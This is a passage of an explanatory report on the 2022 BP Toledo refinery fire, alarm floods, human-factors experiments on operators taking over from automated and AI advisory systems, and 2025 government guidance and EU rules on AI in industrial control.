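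The water upset the gas plant, which sent surges of liquid towards the hydrotreater. Soon after 7 a.m., a relief valve there began opening and closing so violently that the pipes shook. Operators outside asked at 7:48 to bypass the shaking section. They got approval at 7:55, but by then they couldn't reach the bypass valve because a leak had started near it. At 8:12 a small drain pipe broke off, and the staff shut down the hydrotreater.

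With the hydrotreater down, the gas plant had no outlet for its naphtha. The staff closed the naphtha valve to the gas plant and fully opened the gas bypass, but left the absorber tower's gas inlet open. They considered the gas plant "in bypass", although an open pipe still connected its tower to the mix drum.

### A valve with no travel left

The overhead drum now had one outlet, the line to storage. According to the Board's timeline, the control valve on that line was fully open from 1:37 p.m. until after the fire. Between 1:30 and 3:30 p.m., the drum's level was above its second and more urgent alarm limit, 70%, most of the time. The flow exceeded the flow meter's maximum of 10,000 barrels a day, so the meter could not measure it.

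This was the unannounced form of handoff, in which the controller stays on but has nothing left to adjust. If $V$ is the drum's volume and $L$ the fraction of it that is full, then

$$V\frac{dL}{dt}=F_{in}-F_{out},\qquad F_{out}\le F_{max}$$

The controller can hold the drum's level by matching the outflow to the inflow $F_{in}$, as long as $F_{in}$ is below the valve's capacity $F_{max}$. Above that capacity, the level rises whatever the controller does, and only someone who can reduce the inflow or find another outlet can control it.

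The level alone doesn't show that this has happened. Shortly before the last upset, the drum was steady at 47%, which looked healthy, but the valve was already fully open. The level then climbed from 65% to 89% in less than two minutes. If the gauge covers the drum's full volume of about 15,000 gallons, naphtha was arriving roughly 60,000 barrels a day faster than it was leaving. That difference is about six times the most the flow meter can measure.

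An alarm on the valve, as well as on the level, can alert operators to this kind of handoff. An alarm set to sound when the valve has been more than 95% open for five minutes would have gone off about five hours before the fire. It would have needed to come with an instruction, such as to reduce the crude feed, because the operators had no easy way to get more flow out of the drum. A larger manual valve bypassed the control valve, but someone had to go outside to open it, a sticker on it read "Open with Caution", and the Board found no procedure for using it.

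### What the night shift did not know

The crude tower also had problems. During the day shift, its pressure exceeded the lowest relief-valve setting 11 times. The tower repeatedly lost its pumparounds, which are loops that draw hot liquid from the tower, cool it and return it. The high-pressure alarm sounded for about eight hours.

Between 3 and 4 p.m., managers and engineers met to discuss the tower. They considered shutting it down or putting it in "circulation", a holding state in which the crude feed stops and the oil already inside keeps circulating at a lower furnace temperature. They decided against both, but the meeting notes included an instruction to lower the furnace temperature to steady the pressure. One participant wrote an email summarising the outcome but never sent it. The Board found no evidence that anyone told the night shift's control room about the agreed actions.

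The night shift began arriving a little after 4 p.m. The refinery's board operators ran the process from the control room, and one of them had handover instructions to restore the pumparounds. The day shift had closed the valve at the bottom of the absorber tower, so any naphtha entering the tower couldn't drain out. The board operators didn't know the valve was closed.

The regular board operator had worked alone in the control room for less than a month. The refinery had called in a second board operator with six years' experience, but the plant's condition was new even to senior staff. The night shift's refinery coordinator, who ran the control room, told investigators that he had "never seen it operate like that" and had no technical instructions for running it. The operators faced conditions their training had not covered. Unlike a learned controller, they could reason about the physics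 and ask colleagues, but both take time.

The operators' training had not prepared them well for upsets. The refinery had a simulator for at least one other unit but none for the crude tower, and board operators often qualified on the tower with little or no experience handling upsets. After the fire, OSHA, the US workplace-safety regulator, warned BP that rotating operators among several jobs could reduce their expertise on any one unit.

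### Two improvised remedies

At 4:56 p.m. a night-shift board operator began cutting the light crude, which made up 32% of the feed. Light crude yields more naphtha than heavy crude, so using less of it made sense when the naphtha had only one outlet. The flow of light crude reached zero within about 15 minutes. A pump supplying heavy crude automatically sped up to keep the total feed constant, so the composition of the tower's feed changed abruptly.

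The new mixture took about 40 minutes to reach the tower. The pumparounds then had too little liquid to cool the tower, so the temperature rose and the more volatile material boiled off in a surge, sending more naphtha to the overhead drum. The cut would probably have reduced the flow of naphtha in the long run, so the operator's reasoning may have been right about steady operation but wrong about the next hour. Because of the delay, he had finished making the change before he could see any of its effects.

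By 5:41 p.m. the drum was 89% full. If it overflowed, liquid could reach a compressor and force another unit to shut down. The two board operators looked for somewhere to put the naphtha and thought of the idle gas plant.

| Time (p.m.) | Event |
|---|---|
| 5:41 | The operators open the naphtha valve to the gas plant |
| 5:53 | High-level alarms sound for the absorber tower |
| 6:06 | A board operator temporarily hides those alarms |
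| 6:09 | Naphtha starts to overflow into the mix drum |
| 6:16 | The control room asks outside operators to check the mix drum |
| 6:20 | The crude tower's furnace emits black smoke as naphtha reaches it |
| 6:27 | The coordinator orders a shutdown of the refinery |
| About 6:38 | The Morrissey brothers open a maintenance valve on the mix drum |
| 6:46 | The vapour cloud ignites |
| 7:04 | A board operator closes the naphtha valve to the gas plant |

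The control room told the outside operators to drain the mix drum "as fast as you guys can". The drain to the closed flare system could carry about 9,800 barrels a day, but naphtha was flowing into the gas plant at more than 18,700 barrels a day, the most the flow meter could measure. A second drain, to the sewer, didn't empty the drum either. The brothers, one of them a trainee, then opened valves that released the liquid onto the ground. The refinery's general draining procedure prohibited this, but the refinery had no procedure for a high level in the mix drum.

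They may not have known that the liquid was naphtha. Others on the shift thought it was a solution of amine in water, which usually collected there and doesn't burn. The brothers wore breathing apparatus because amine solution can give off toxic hydrogen sulphide, but the apparatus couldn't protect them from a fire.

Operators could have identified the liquid by comparing the drum's two gauges. One calculated the level from the liquid's pressure, using the density of amine solution. Naphtha is about two-thirds as dense, so this gauge stopped at 67%. The other, a radar gauge unaffected by density, showed that the liquid had reached the top of the gauge's range. When the brothers opened a valve beside the pressure gauge, the gauge's reading fell to zero, and a board operator took this to mean that the drum was emptying. A nearby gas detector was sounding an alarm outside, but a configuration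 error had disabled that alarm in the control room.

### How one upset becomes 3,700 alarms

Between 6:50 a.m. and 6:49 p.m., the console for this part of the refinery received 3,712 alarms, an average of 52 every ten minutes. In the worst ten minutes of the night shift, it received 281, or about one every two seconds. According to industry guidance, one operator can handle at most about ten alarms in ten minutes. The Engineering Equipment and Materials Users Association warns that an operator who receives more than 100 in ten minutes is very likely to abandon the alarm system.

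Alarm floods arise because engineers usually set a limit for each measurement separately, while an upset moves many measurements together. When a hydrotreater shuts down, its flows, temperatures and pressures all leave their normal ranges, and soon so do those of the units connected to it. Some measurements hover near their limits and set off a new alarm each time they cross. In the 75 minutes before the fire, alarms sounded 765 times, and six of them accounted for 47% of that total.

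The most frequent of the six alarms was for high flow from the gas plant to the mix drum, and it pointed to the source of the naphtha. At one point it sounded 22 times in a minute, but the Board found no evidence that anyone in the control room acted on it.

Engineers can reduce alarm floods in several ways. In alarm rationalisation, they review every alarm and keep only those that require the operator to act. A deadband stops an alarm from sounding repeatedly when a reading fluctuates around the alarm limit. For example, an alarm that sounds at 70% might clear only when the level falls below 67%. A short delay before the alarm sounds or clears has a similar effect. State-based suppression turns off alarms that are irrelevant in the plant's current state, such as a low-flow alarm in a unit that is shut down.

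Operators can also "shelve" an alarm, which hides it for a limited time. The board operator shelved the absorber tower's high-level alarms three minutes before the overflow. Suppressing alarms has its own risk, because operators can find it hard to tell a nuisance alarm from a vital one during a flood of alarms.

The Board concludes that better use of deadbands and delays would have made the flood more manageable, and that the operators could then have prevented or stopped the flow of naphtha. That may be too optimistic, because the 765 alarms came from 203 sources. If each source had sounded only once, the operators would still have received 27 alarms every ten minutes, almost three times the guideline. Removing repeats would have made the important alarms easier to find, but ending the flood would have required suppressing whole groups of alarms or stabilizing the process.

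A refinery can also meet its target for alarm performance despite a long flood. The International Society of Automation (ISA) recommends that an alarm system spend less than about 1% of its time in flood, measured over at least 30 days. One per cent of 30 days is 7.2 hours, so a refinery could meet the target in a month when one operator was overwhelmed for seven hours of a single shift. Engineers could identify that shift if there were also targets for the length and peak rate of each flood. They would then have a reason to fix the alarms before the next upset, although the extra targets wouldn't help the operator during the flood itself.

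### The decision to keep running

By 3 p.m. the crude tower's pressure had exceeded the relief setting eight times, and the overhead drum had been above its more urgent alarm limit for about two hours. There was still a case for keeping the tower running. It was beginning to stabilise by 4:30, and shutting it down would have meant restarting it later, which is also dangerous. The explosion that killed 15 workers at BP's Texas City refinery in 2005 happened during a restart.

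The Board nevertheless counts the failure to stop among the causes of the accident, and its criticism is fair even without hindsight. The only outlet for the naphtha was already at capacity, so another upset would send naphtha somewhere unplanned. Circulation would have avoided both a full shutdown and continued feed. The refinery had written guidelines for it, though they were in a start-up procedure.

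Refinery rules allowed any worker to stop unsafe work, but in practice one person has to recognise the danger and contradict a group under pressure. A board operator told investigators that he had seen the evening's events as a "normal upset" and thought "we can get this". The coordinator ordered a shutdown only after naphtha had entered the furnaces.

After the fire, the refinery's new owner wrote a procedure that specifies when to shut the tower down or put it in circulation. According to the Board, operators following it would have stopped normal operation before noon, nearly seven hours before the fire. Like a Simplex switch, such a rule has to take effect while recovery is still possible. With this one in place, the night shift also would not have had to argue for a shutdown.

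### The interlock that the designers removed

The gas plant's designers had included an interlock on the absorber tower to close the naphtha valve automatically when the level got too high. Reviewers deleted it in 2016 because they considered relief valves sufficient. Those valves protect the tower from excess pressure but do not stop liquid from leaving through a side pipe. The furnaces had safety instrumented systems, but these could act only once naphtha was in the fuel gas piping. Preventing an overflow therefore depended on operators responding to alarms.

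The absorber tower's alarms came 16 minutes before it overflowed. An interlock would have had plenty of time to respond, but the operators were receiving an alarm at least every 13 seconds. An interlock wouldn't have stopped the overhead drum from filling, which might have forced another unit to shut down. The operators were trying to avoid that shutdown, but it would probably have been much less dangerous than sending naphtha to the furnaces.

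The same overflow had happened in November 2019, when a board operator opened the same valve to relieve the same drum after a loss of steam. Naphtha reached the mix drum through the bypass, but the operators closed the valve before the naphtha got to the furnaces. BP's investigators recommended measures against ice-like deposits that had blocked another part of the gas plant, but they didn't recommend any lasting protection against the overflow. As with the earlier airspeed failures on the A330, a successful recovery made it easier to overlook how much depended on the people involved.

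### The Board's recommendations

The Board issued seven recommendations in June 2024. Four are for the Ohio Refining Company, which now runs the refinery:

- Install engineered overflow protection that doesn't rely solely on people.
- Broaden the policy on abnormal situations, and include guidance on when to stop.
- Give workers clear authority to stop unsafe work, and train them to use it.
- Reduce the length and peak rate of alarm floods.

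In two more recommendations, the U.S. Chemical Safety Board asks the American Petroleum Institute for guidance on preventing overflows, one for fuel gas drums and one for pressure vessels in general. In the last, it asks ISA to add targets for individual alarm floods to its standard. The board said in its press release that it made no recommendations to BP because BP no longer operates the refinery (U.S. Chemical Safety Board, 2024).

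The Board has since ruled on at least two of the seven recommendations. It closed the refinery's alarm recommendation as acceptably completed on 19 December 2024. According to the U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *Recommendation Status Change Summary*, the company now analyses alarm floods daily as well as monthly and follows up whenever a console exceeds a set number of alarms in ten minutes. The summary describes alarm performance on the crude tower's console as "significantly improved" but gives no figures, and the Board relied on information from the company. The recommendation to ISA was still open in May 2025. *Board Action Report* (Messer, 2025) records that the Board accepted ISA's plan and timetable for carrying it out.

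The company had also made physical changes by the time the Board published its report. A stop now limits flow through the naphtha valve to about 10,000 barrels a day, down from an estimated 30,000 when fully open. The mix drum drains automatically, and an alarm sounds when its two gauges give different readings. The limit on the valve is probably the most valuable change, because it works even if nobody notices an alarm.

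### If a learned controller had been running the tower

Nobody has tested a learned controller on these events, so we can only infer its likely effects. It might have helped by changing the crude mix more gradually, particularly if it had been trained on simulated losses of the pumparounds. A simple limit on how fast anyone can change the mix, which the Board suggests, would do much the same. A learned controller could also have run the steadier units, leaving the operators more time for the crude tower. A monitor for unfamiliar conditions would probably have added less, because the staff already knew that the plant was in an abnormal state and needed a safe way to run it or a clear reason to stop.

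A controller trained on the refinery's records might also have made matters worse. It would have had little or no data on running the tower with storage as the only outlet, and only about six weeks of readings from the new water gauge. It would have learned from older records that 69% was safe. If the records showed less naphtha whenever the feed contained less light crude, it could have made the same cut as the operator.

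Switching the controller off in the morning would have given the operators more loops to run by hand during an alarm flood. Leaving it on could have been worse if it kept the tower's pressure steady, because the managers would have had even less reason to stop while the storage valve was fully open. If the missing interlock had been installed, it would have closed the naphtha valve regardless of who or what had opened it.

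## Experiments on operators who must take over

The Toledo operators had been running the plant themselves all day and still didn't realise where the naphtha was going. Someone who has spent the day watching an automatic controller is probably worse prepared. *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983), a paper on process plants, explains why. Engineers automate the tasks they know how to automate and leave the operator with the rest, usually monitoring the automatic system and taking over when it fails. Taking over is the hardest part of the job, and automation removes the everyday work that used to prepare people for it.

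An experienced operator can move a process to a new setpoint quickly and smoothly with a few actions, while an inexperienced one makes it oscillate around the target. The skill of judging when and how far to move a valve fades without use, so an expert who has watched a controller for years may behave like a beginner. On the distillation column, this operator might add too much steam, see the tray overheat, and be unable to tell whether the original fault or the correction caused it.

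Operators need time to learn what the plant is currently doing. Bainbridge notes that operators who ran plants by hand might arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process. When an alarm calls an operator to take over from a failing controller, the operator has to act without that feel. Monitoring beforehand doesn't provide it either, because even highly motivated people can't keep their attention on a display where little happens for more than about half an hour. Making them keep a log doesn't solve this, since people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

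Companies install automatic control because it does the job better than the operator, and then ask the operator to check that it is doing the job well. According to Bainbridge, people can check a computer's decisions in detail only if the computer uses methods they can follow and works at a speed they can keep up with. A PID loop comes fairly close to meeting these conditions, but a neural network with thousands of fitted parameters does not.

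Bainbridge based her paper on earlier studies and plant experience, not on a new experiment. She also gives a reason the problem could stay hidden for years. The people monitoring automated plants in 1983 had previously run them by hand, and she describes the plants as "riding on their skills". The veterans at Yokkaichi are in the same position today, because they adjusted the ENEOS column's valves themselves until 2022.

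Later experiments let us separate three causes of a poor takeover: the operator has lost awareness of the process, has lost the skill to run it, or trusts the automation when it is wrong.

### Lost awareness

In *The Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problem and Level of Control in Automation* (1995), Endsley and Kiris had people do a navigation task with an expert system, a program that recommends decisions. When the program failed and participants had to decide for themselves, they were slower than before. Low awareness of the situation was associated with slow decisions. In *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids* (2012), Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch note that the loss was greatest with a "consensual" version of the program, which resembled an aid that acts once the user agrees.

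Endsley and Kiris think the most likely reason for the lower awareness is a shift from active to passive processing. People approving an answer may not have to attend to the facts behind it, as they would if they worked it out themselves. The experiment doesn't fully separate this effect from lack of practice, which could also slow people down.

### Lost skill

Manzey and colleagues tested people on a simulated life-support system for a space capsule, a task they designed to make mental demands like those of a control room. Automatic loops hold oxygen, pressure, carbon dioxide, temperature and humidity within range until a fault occurs, such as a stuck valve or failed sensor. The operator then has to identify the fault, order the right repair, and control the affected subsystem by hand for the 60 seconds the repair takes. Meanwhile, the operator has to record carbon dioxide readings every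 minute and respond to a signal on the screen.

The 56 participants were engineering students who had trained the day before and passed a test. Fourteen of them worked without help throughout, and the others were split into three groups of 14, each with a different aid. The diagnosis aid only named the fault. The advice aid also listed the actions to take, and the acting aid carried them out once the participant confirmed the diagnosis. The aids were available only in the middle three of five 40-minute blocks, so everyone worked by hand in the first and last.

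| Aid | Time to diagnose a fault | Time with oxygen out of range | Manual control of oxygen afterwards | Followed a wrong diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis aid | 28.3 s | 142.5 s | Improved | 6 of 14 |
| Advice aid | 28.5 s | 137.6 s | Improved | 7 of 14 |
| Acting aid | 20.9 s | 103.1 s | Slightly worse | 5 of 14 |

All three aids raised the share of correct diagnoses to about 100%, from between 81% and 86% in the first block. The aid that acted for participants gave the best results while it worked. But after it was removed, its users kept the oxygen in range slightly less well than they had at the start, while users of the other aids had improved considerably. The difference is statistically significant but modest. Based on the published test statistic, whether the aid had acted for participants explains only about a tenth of the variation in how much their control changed.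 Diagnosis did not get worse in any group.

The result is weak evidence that automation erodes an established skill. The students had only just learned the task, so the acting aid may have kept them from improving at stabilising the system rather than weakening a skill they already had. They were more like operators who joined the ENEOS plant after 2022 than like its veterans. But the experiment may also understate such effects, because the students used the aids for only two hours, and Manzey and colleagues point out that the effects take months or years to develop in real work.

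Users of the acting aid fell behind only in the part of the task that the aid had been doing for them. If a learned controller moves the valves while operators still diagnose faults, the operators are therefore more likely to get out of practice at moving valves than at diagnosing faults.

### Misplaced trust

Towards the end of the fourth block, each aid gave one wrong diagnosis, and 18 of the 42 participants with an aid (43%) followed it. Of the 14 participants without an aid, 13 diagnosed the same fault correctly. The researchers had warned participants that the aids were not perfectly reliable and told them to check every diagnosis.

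Of the 18 participants who followed the aid's wrong diagnosis, 11 had opened every reading they needed to see that it was wrong. They spent no longer on each of these readings than they had when the aid was right, whereas the participants who caught the error spent longer on them.

The researchers examined this more closely in a second experiment with 88 students and the acting aid. They stopped the simulation as soon as a participant had accepted or rejected a wrong diagnosis, and asked what the participant had seen. Eleven participants had accepted the wrong diagnosis. Six of them had not opened all the necessary readings. Four had opened them but could not report them correctly, and three of these four remembered a normal nitrogen flow when the display had shown a much lower one. Only one knew that the readings contradicted the aid and followed the aid anyway.

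So people had usually either stopped collecting the evidence or stopped taking it in. They seldom weighed it and then decided to trust the aid instead. This is a serious problem for a learned controller that only makes recommendations. A record that the operator opened the right trends before accepting a recommendation doesn't prove that the review worked.

Misplaced trust can delay the takeover, whereas loss of awareness or skill makes the operator perform worse after taking over. An operator who trusts a failing controller may not step in until the valve has no travel left.

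### Does more automation make the fall harder?

Many researchers expect that the more automation helps in routine conditions, the worse things go when it fails. They call this the lumberjack effect, because taller trees fall harder. In *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues (2020) summarise the main evidence for it, their 2014 meta-analysis of 18 experiments. With a higher degree of automation (DOA), people performed better and had less work while the automation functioned, but they performed worse after it failed and were less aware of the situation.

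The meta-analysis measures these relationships with rank correlations, which run from −1 to 1. The degree of automation had an average correlation of 0.51 with routine performance, −0.34 with manual performance after a breakdown (nine experiments) and −0.29 with awareness (11 experiments). The individual results varied a good deal. Of the 11 experiments on awareness, five found a loss, four found no effect and two found a gain.

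Performance after a breakdown seemed to fall most steeply where automation went from analysing information to choosing actions, with a correlation of −0.90. This figure supports the direction of the effect much better than its size. Only two of the six experiments in this comparison measured manual performance after a breakdown. Both came from the Berlin group, and one was the life-support experiment with 56 students. Rank correlations also ignore how far apart the results are, so the modest difference in that experiment counts as a correlation of −0.82. The −0.90 is therefore a weaker reason than it appears to keep learned controllers in an advisory role, or even to stop them from recommending actions.

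Few of the 18 experiments used professional operators doing realistic work. Jamieson and Skraaning (2020), in *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, tried to fill this gap by studying expert operators in a full-scope nuclear plant simulator. The crews tested the plant's pressure relief system with a computerised procedure system, which the researchers set to manual operation or to one of three higher degrees of automation. During the test, a valve failed to close. Crews with more automation handled the failure no worse than the others, and they scored higher on the researchers' own measure of situation awareness. Jamieson and Skraaning concluded that the lumberjack model has "little to offer designers" of complex systems.

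Wickens and colleagues object that the procedure system kept working when a valve in the plant malfunctioned, and a working aid could well help a crew deal with a broken valve. A test of the lumberjack effect would have required the aid to disappear or give wrong instructions. They also question the measure of awareness, which was based on asking operators how important various readings were. An operator can know that a valve's position matters without knowing whether the valve is open.

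They raise three other objections. The study did not measure routine performance, so it could not show a trade-off between performance in routine operation and performance during failures. Operators reported feeling more out of the loop with more automation, but Jamieson and Skraaning discounted these reports because performance had not suffered. Each condition had only eight crews. If the same eight crews work under two conditions, and the difference in their handling times varies by three minutes from crew to crew, a study has at least an 80% chance of detecting an average slowdown only if the slowdown is about three and a half minutes or more. A smaller delay could still matter in a fast upset.

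For plants with learned controllers, the most important objection is that the aid was working, so the nuclear study provides little evidence about taking over from a controller that has failed. The study does suggest that trained crews can cope with a fault elsewhere in the plant while their automation keeps working. This situation is common, but experiments on students rarely cover it.

The evidence for the lumberjack effect has the opposite weakness. It includes automation failures, but mostly among people with a few hours' training on simplified tasks. In a reply to fellow researcher Kaber, Jamieson and Skraaning argue that complex technological systems differ in kind from simple ones, so results from one can't predict performance in the other. According to the slides for Jamieson and Skraaning (2018), *Apostasy in Level of Automation Modelling*, their doubts grew out of a series of studies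 dating back to 1997, many of them in the Halden Reactor Project's simulator. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) uses both licensed operators and novices in its own research, and considers that each source of data has strengths and weaknesses.

Jamieson and Skraaning are right that nobody should assume the effect is the same size in a refinery as in the laboratory. But their study gives no reason to think that professionals are immune to it when the automation itself fails. Wickens and colleagues also consider it an open question how strong the effect is in real work. The crew of flight 447 were professionals, so it would be prudent to design plants as if the effect were real until someone tests professional crews on an aid that breaks down or misleads them.

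### Trials of AI advice in a chemical control room

Newer experiments have tested AI that advises operators during upsets. *Analyzing Operator States and the Impact of AI-Enhanced Decision Support* (Abbas, Amazu and colleagues, 2024) describes an experiment in which 47 people ran a simulated formaldehyde plant, some with an AI recommendation system and others without. The system combines deep reinforcement learning with a dynamic influence diagram, a network of causes, decisions and probabilities that experts build from their knowledge of the plant. It detects deviations and recommends specific actions and settings.

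Participants with the system performed better and reported less workload. The effect on awareness is less clear. The researchers report an increase in the abstract, but warn in the introduction that awareness may fall and that operators may rely on the system too much. They measured awareness with both self-ratings and questions during the task, and these two measures can disagree, as they did in the nuclear simulator.

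Abbas and colleagues also cite an earlier trial of advice on abnormal procedures in nuclear plants, in which a support system reduced both errors and decision time by 25% among 32 graduate students. These are real benefits, and such advice might have helped the night shift at Toledo. But the trial compared people who had working advice with people who had none, so, like the middle blocks of the life-support experiment taken alone, it doesn't show what happens when the advice is wrong or stops.

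The Torino and Dublin team also trained a statistical model to predict, from the process data and a participant's actions, whether that person would handle an upset successfully. It was right 95.8% of the time. Such a model could show that an operator needs help while the upset can still be controlled. Its accuracy is hard to judge without knowing how many participants succeeded, because if nine in ten did, a program that always predicted success would be right 90% of the time.

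The team suggests that a future version could take control and ask the operator to approve an automatic recovery, as the acting aid did. This design would probably give the best results while its diagnoses were correct, but operators would get less practice in the actions they would need if it failed.

### Practising the takeover

Bainbridge suggests that operators run the process by hand for a short period in each shift. None of these experiments tested such a schedule in a working plant. The best indirect support comes from the life-support experiment, in which people who continued to carry out the actions themselves kept improving. However, they dealt with six faults every 40 minutes, far more practice than operators would get in a plant. On the ENEOS column, where operators used to adjust the valves about every 15 minutes, an hour of manual control would involve only about four adjustments.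 That may be enough to keep an experienced operator in practice, but a newcomer would probably need more to become as skilled.

The evidence is better for practice with failures. In the experiment with 88 students, everyone received the explicit warning, but half also met a wrong diagnosis at the start of their session. Two of these 44 (4.5%) followed another wrong diagnosis at the end, compared with nine of the other 44 (20.4%). The first group's trust in the aid largely recovered as it gave correct diagnoses again, but they kept checking it more thoroughly.

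The gap amounts to seven people, and the longest sessions lasted two hours, so the experiment doesn't show how often a plant would have to repeat the lesson. It is still a good reason to include a wrong but plausible recommendation in simulator training. A drill in which the learned controller switches off prepares operators for an abrupt disconnection, but it gives them no practice in noticing that a controller has gone wrong while still running.

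Bainbridge warns against creating failures in the real system to keep operators alert, because they would stop trusting the system. She writes that a very simple simulator is enough for learning the basic behavior of a process, but that learning to react quickly and accurately requires a realistic one. No simulator can include a fault that nobody has thought of. To handle those faults, operators need practice in solving unfamiliar problems with the information available, since written procedures can't cover every case.

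### Better displays and earlier warnings

A display can show how near a controller is to its limits, for example by marking a steam valve at 90% of its travel or a feed composition at the edge of the training data. Bainbridge was already concerned about faults that automatic control hides, like the deposits in the reboiler. She recommended that the automation monitor for unusual movements as well as missed targets, and that automatic systems "fail obviously".

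This seems to conflict with graceful degradation, which Bainbridge advises against for computers because a gradual decline is hard to notice. A series of fallback controllers can degrade gracefully and still make the decline noticeable if each switch to the next controller sets off its own alarm. The operator then knows that the column has gone from learned control to PID, even though the temperature has barely changed.

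There is little evidence that better displays improve takeovers. The 2014 meta-analysis found no effect of display design on the trade-off, but it included so few experiments that it could easily have missed one. The life-support results also suggest that adding information to a screen isn't enough, since 11 people opened all the readings that contradicted the aid and still followed it. A program should therefore make the comparison itself. An alarm with an instruction, like the one that Toledo's storage valve needed, is much easier for a tired operator to use than two trends side by side, although it only works for problems that the designers foresaw.

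An earlier warning gives the operator time to rebuild awareness, but probably not all of it. Suppose the operator in the tank example needs the 15 to 30 minutes that Bainbridge's manual operators took before a shift. With the level rising by 2% a minute, the handoff would have to happen when the tank is between 27% and 57% full, instead of at the 67% that allows ten minutes for diagnosis. An alarm at 27% would sound during normal operation. In many upsets, the operator will therefore have to steady the process before understanding it.

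Bainbridge recommends that operators practise responses until they can carry them out without thinking, which can "buy time" for diagnosis. If a shutdown is simple and cheap, she recommends automating it. If a failure develops within seconds, she considers a reliable automatic response essential, whatever it costs. If engineers can't provide one and the consequences of failure would be unacceptable, she argues that they should not build the process.

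### Automation that shares the task

Automation can also leave part of the work to the operator all the time. *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999), by Endsley and Kaber, tested several ways of dividing the work between operator and automation, including during automation failures, with 30 participants. According to Manzey and colleagues, participants had trouble returning to manual control mainly when the automation had been carrying out the actions. Their own results agree, and they recommend something like the advice aid as a compromise. The ENEOS operators worked in a similar way for the six months before direct control began, entering the valve settings by hand.

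Manzey and colleagues describe an earlier experiment that suggests the opposite. On much the same life-support task, Lorenz and colleagues tested an aid that acted by itself unless the participant vetoed it within a fixed time. Its users did better than others after a complete breakdown, apparently because they spent the waiting time checking its diagnoses. The result is hard to interpret because the groups differed in time pressure and practice, but it suggests that a compulsory pause before each action might encourage real checking, at least in a process that can tolerate the delay.

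Sharing also has drawbacks. Bainbridge cites a study by Ephrath in which a computer aid made overall performance worse, because people made the decisions anyway and checking the computer added to their work. An operator already dealing with an alarm flood may have no time to review recommendations.

Sharing the work also doesn't protect against misplaced trust. Seven of the 14 people with the advice aid followed its wrong diagnosis, compared with five of the 14 with the acting aid, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Entering valve settings by hand may keep an operator able to run the column, but it won't make the operator notice a bad setting. A plant that uses its learned controller only for advice still has to train its operators with advice that is sometimes wrong.

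## The 2025 guidance on AI in industrial control and the binding rules

Keeping a learned controller in an advisory role is close to what nine government agencies from seven countries now recommend. On 3 December 2025, CISA, the US National Security Agency (NSA), the FBI and the cybersecurity agencies of Australia, Canada, Germany, the Netherlands, New Zealand and the United Kingdom published joint guidance on AI in operational technology, the computers that run physical equipment. It covers dams, waterworks and road traffic as well as chemical plants. The agencies write that the guidance is voluntary and imposes no requirements.

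### What the agencies advise

The agencies call the effect of distribution shift "model drift" and note that changes to the production process can cause it. They advise owners to set safe operating bounds that reveal drift, to keep validating and updating the model, and to test it on separate equipment before running it in the plant.

Under the 2025 guidance, owners should limit active control by AI without a human in the loop, partly for safety and partly because an AI system may respond too slowly for the process. They should set thresholds for returning to non-AI control, for example when the AI's outputs no longer meet performance or safety limits. The AI should also fail "gracefully", without disrupting critical operations, and the plant's safety procedures should explain how to bypass or replace it. Large language models, the technology behind chatbots, "almost certainly should not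 be used to make safety decisions".

The agencies also warn that operators who rely heavily on AI can lose the manual skills they need when it fails. They recommend training, written procedures for intervening, and practice in checking the AI's output against other evidence, such as a separate vibration sensor or the operator's own senses.

### Relying on people who may be out of practice

The guidance relies on human intervention but also gives good reasons to doubt that it will work. "Human in the loop" could mean that a person approves every action, or that a person watches and can step in. The agencies don't clearly distinguish between the two.

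Operators can realistically approve each move only if the controller is slow. ENEOS's operators used to adjust their valves every 15 minutes, and a controller working at that pace would need 96 approvals a day. Google's cooling system chose actions every five minutes, which would require 288. A controller that moves a valve every second makes 86,400 moves a day, too many for anyone to approve. Nobody approves each move of a PID loop either, but engineers understand how a PID loop behaves.

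If the person only watches, the agencies' warnings apply. The agencies write that when AI directly influences control, problems can escalate before operators notice them. They also expect operators who depend on AI to miss safety information that the AI has missed. Human oversight is therefore least reliable when the process is fast or the AI has worked well for years.

In their defence, the agencies would argue that taking part in decisions keeps operators trained and also catches errors. In the life-support experiment, entering the actions by hand helped people's manual control but didn't protect them from wrong advice.

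Thresholds for leaving AI control could resolve much of the tension if the plant returned to conventional automation before involving a person. But the agencies accept either conventional automation or manual control as the fallback, and the right threshold depends on which one the plant has. In the tank example, the threshold is 85% for an automatic fallback and 67% for an operator. Relying on an operator with the 85% threshold would overfill the tank.

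### No takeover times, drills or thresholds

The agencies don't specify how quickly an operator should be able to take over, how often operators should practise doing so, or what values the thresholds should have. The numerical targets in the guidance are for a fictional generator maintenance tool, which should predict failures 30 days ahead and cut downtime by 25%. A second worked example, on monitoring, also concerns a maintenance tool, which has read-only access to plant data, and neither tool can control plant equipment.

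The agencies could have asked each owner to measure its own takeover time, since no single figure would suit every kind of infrastructure. A tank may allow ten minutes and a turbine a few seconds. Suppose that four crews take 6, 8, 9 and 14 minutes to diagnose the tank's fault in unannounced simulator drills. Designing for the average of 9.25 minutes puts the handoff at a tank level of 68.5%. If the slowest crew is on shift, the level then reaches 99.5%, past the 90% limit. Designing for that crew moves the handoff to 59%, which the owner wouldn't know to do without the drills.

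The outside contributors may partly explain the gap. They include BP, five companies that sell networking or security products, and unnamed Australian infrastructure organisations. The guidance is more specific about network design. For example, it recommends sending data out of the plant's network to the AI system so that the AI needs no permanent connection into the plant.

### Which controllers the EU rules cover

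The EU's AI Act is binding, but its requirements for "high-risk" systems don't apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them, largely because technical standards and national authorities weren't ready. An industrial controller can now come under EU rules on AI in three main ways:

| Rules | What they cover | Date of application |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Annex III | Safety components in critical digital infrastructure, road traffic, and water, gas, heating and electricity supply | 2 December 2027 |
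| AI Act, Annex I | Regulated products that need outside assessment, and AI safety components in them | 2 August 2028 |
| Machinery Regulation | Machines, including those with learned safety functions | 20 January 2027, with further AI requirements by 2 August 2028 |

Refineries and chemical plants aren't on the Annex III list. Even for the listed sectors, the draft guidelines require that a government has designated the company using the AI as a "critical entity", according to *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight*, a briefing by the law firm McCann FitzGerald.

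Annex I covers products such as pressure equipment and equipment for explosive atmospheres. A compressor with a built-in learned controller might qualify, but a controller that an owner adds to an existing column's control system probably isn't part of any such product. So if the ENEOS column were in Europe, its controller probably wouldn't count as high-risk under either annex.

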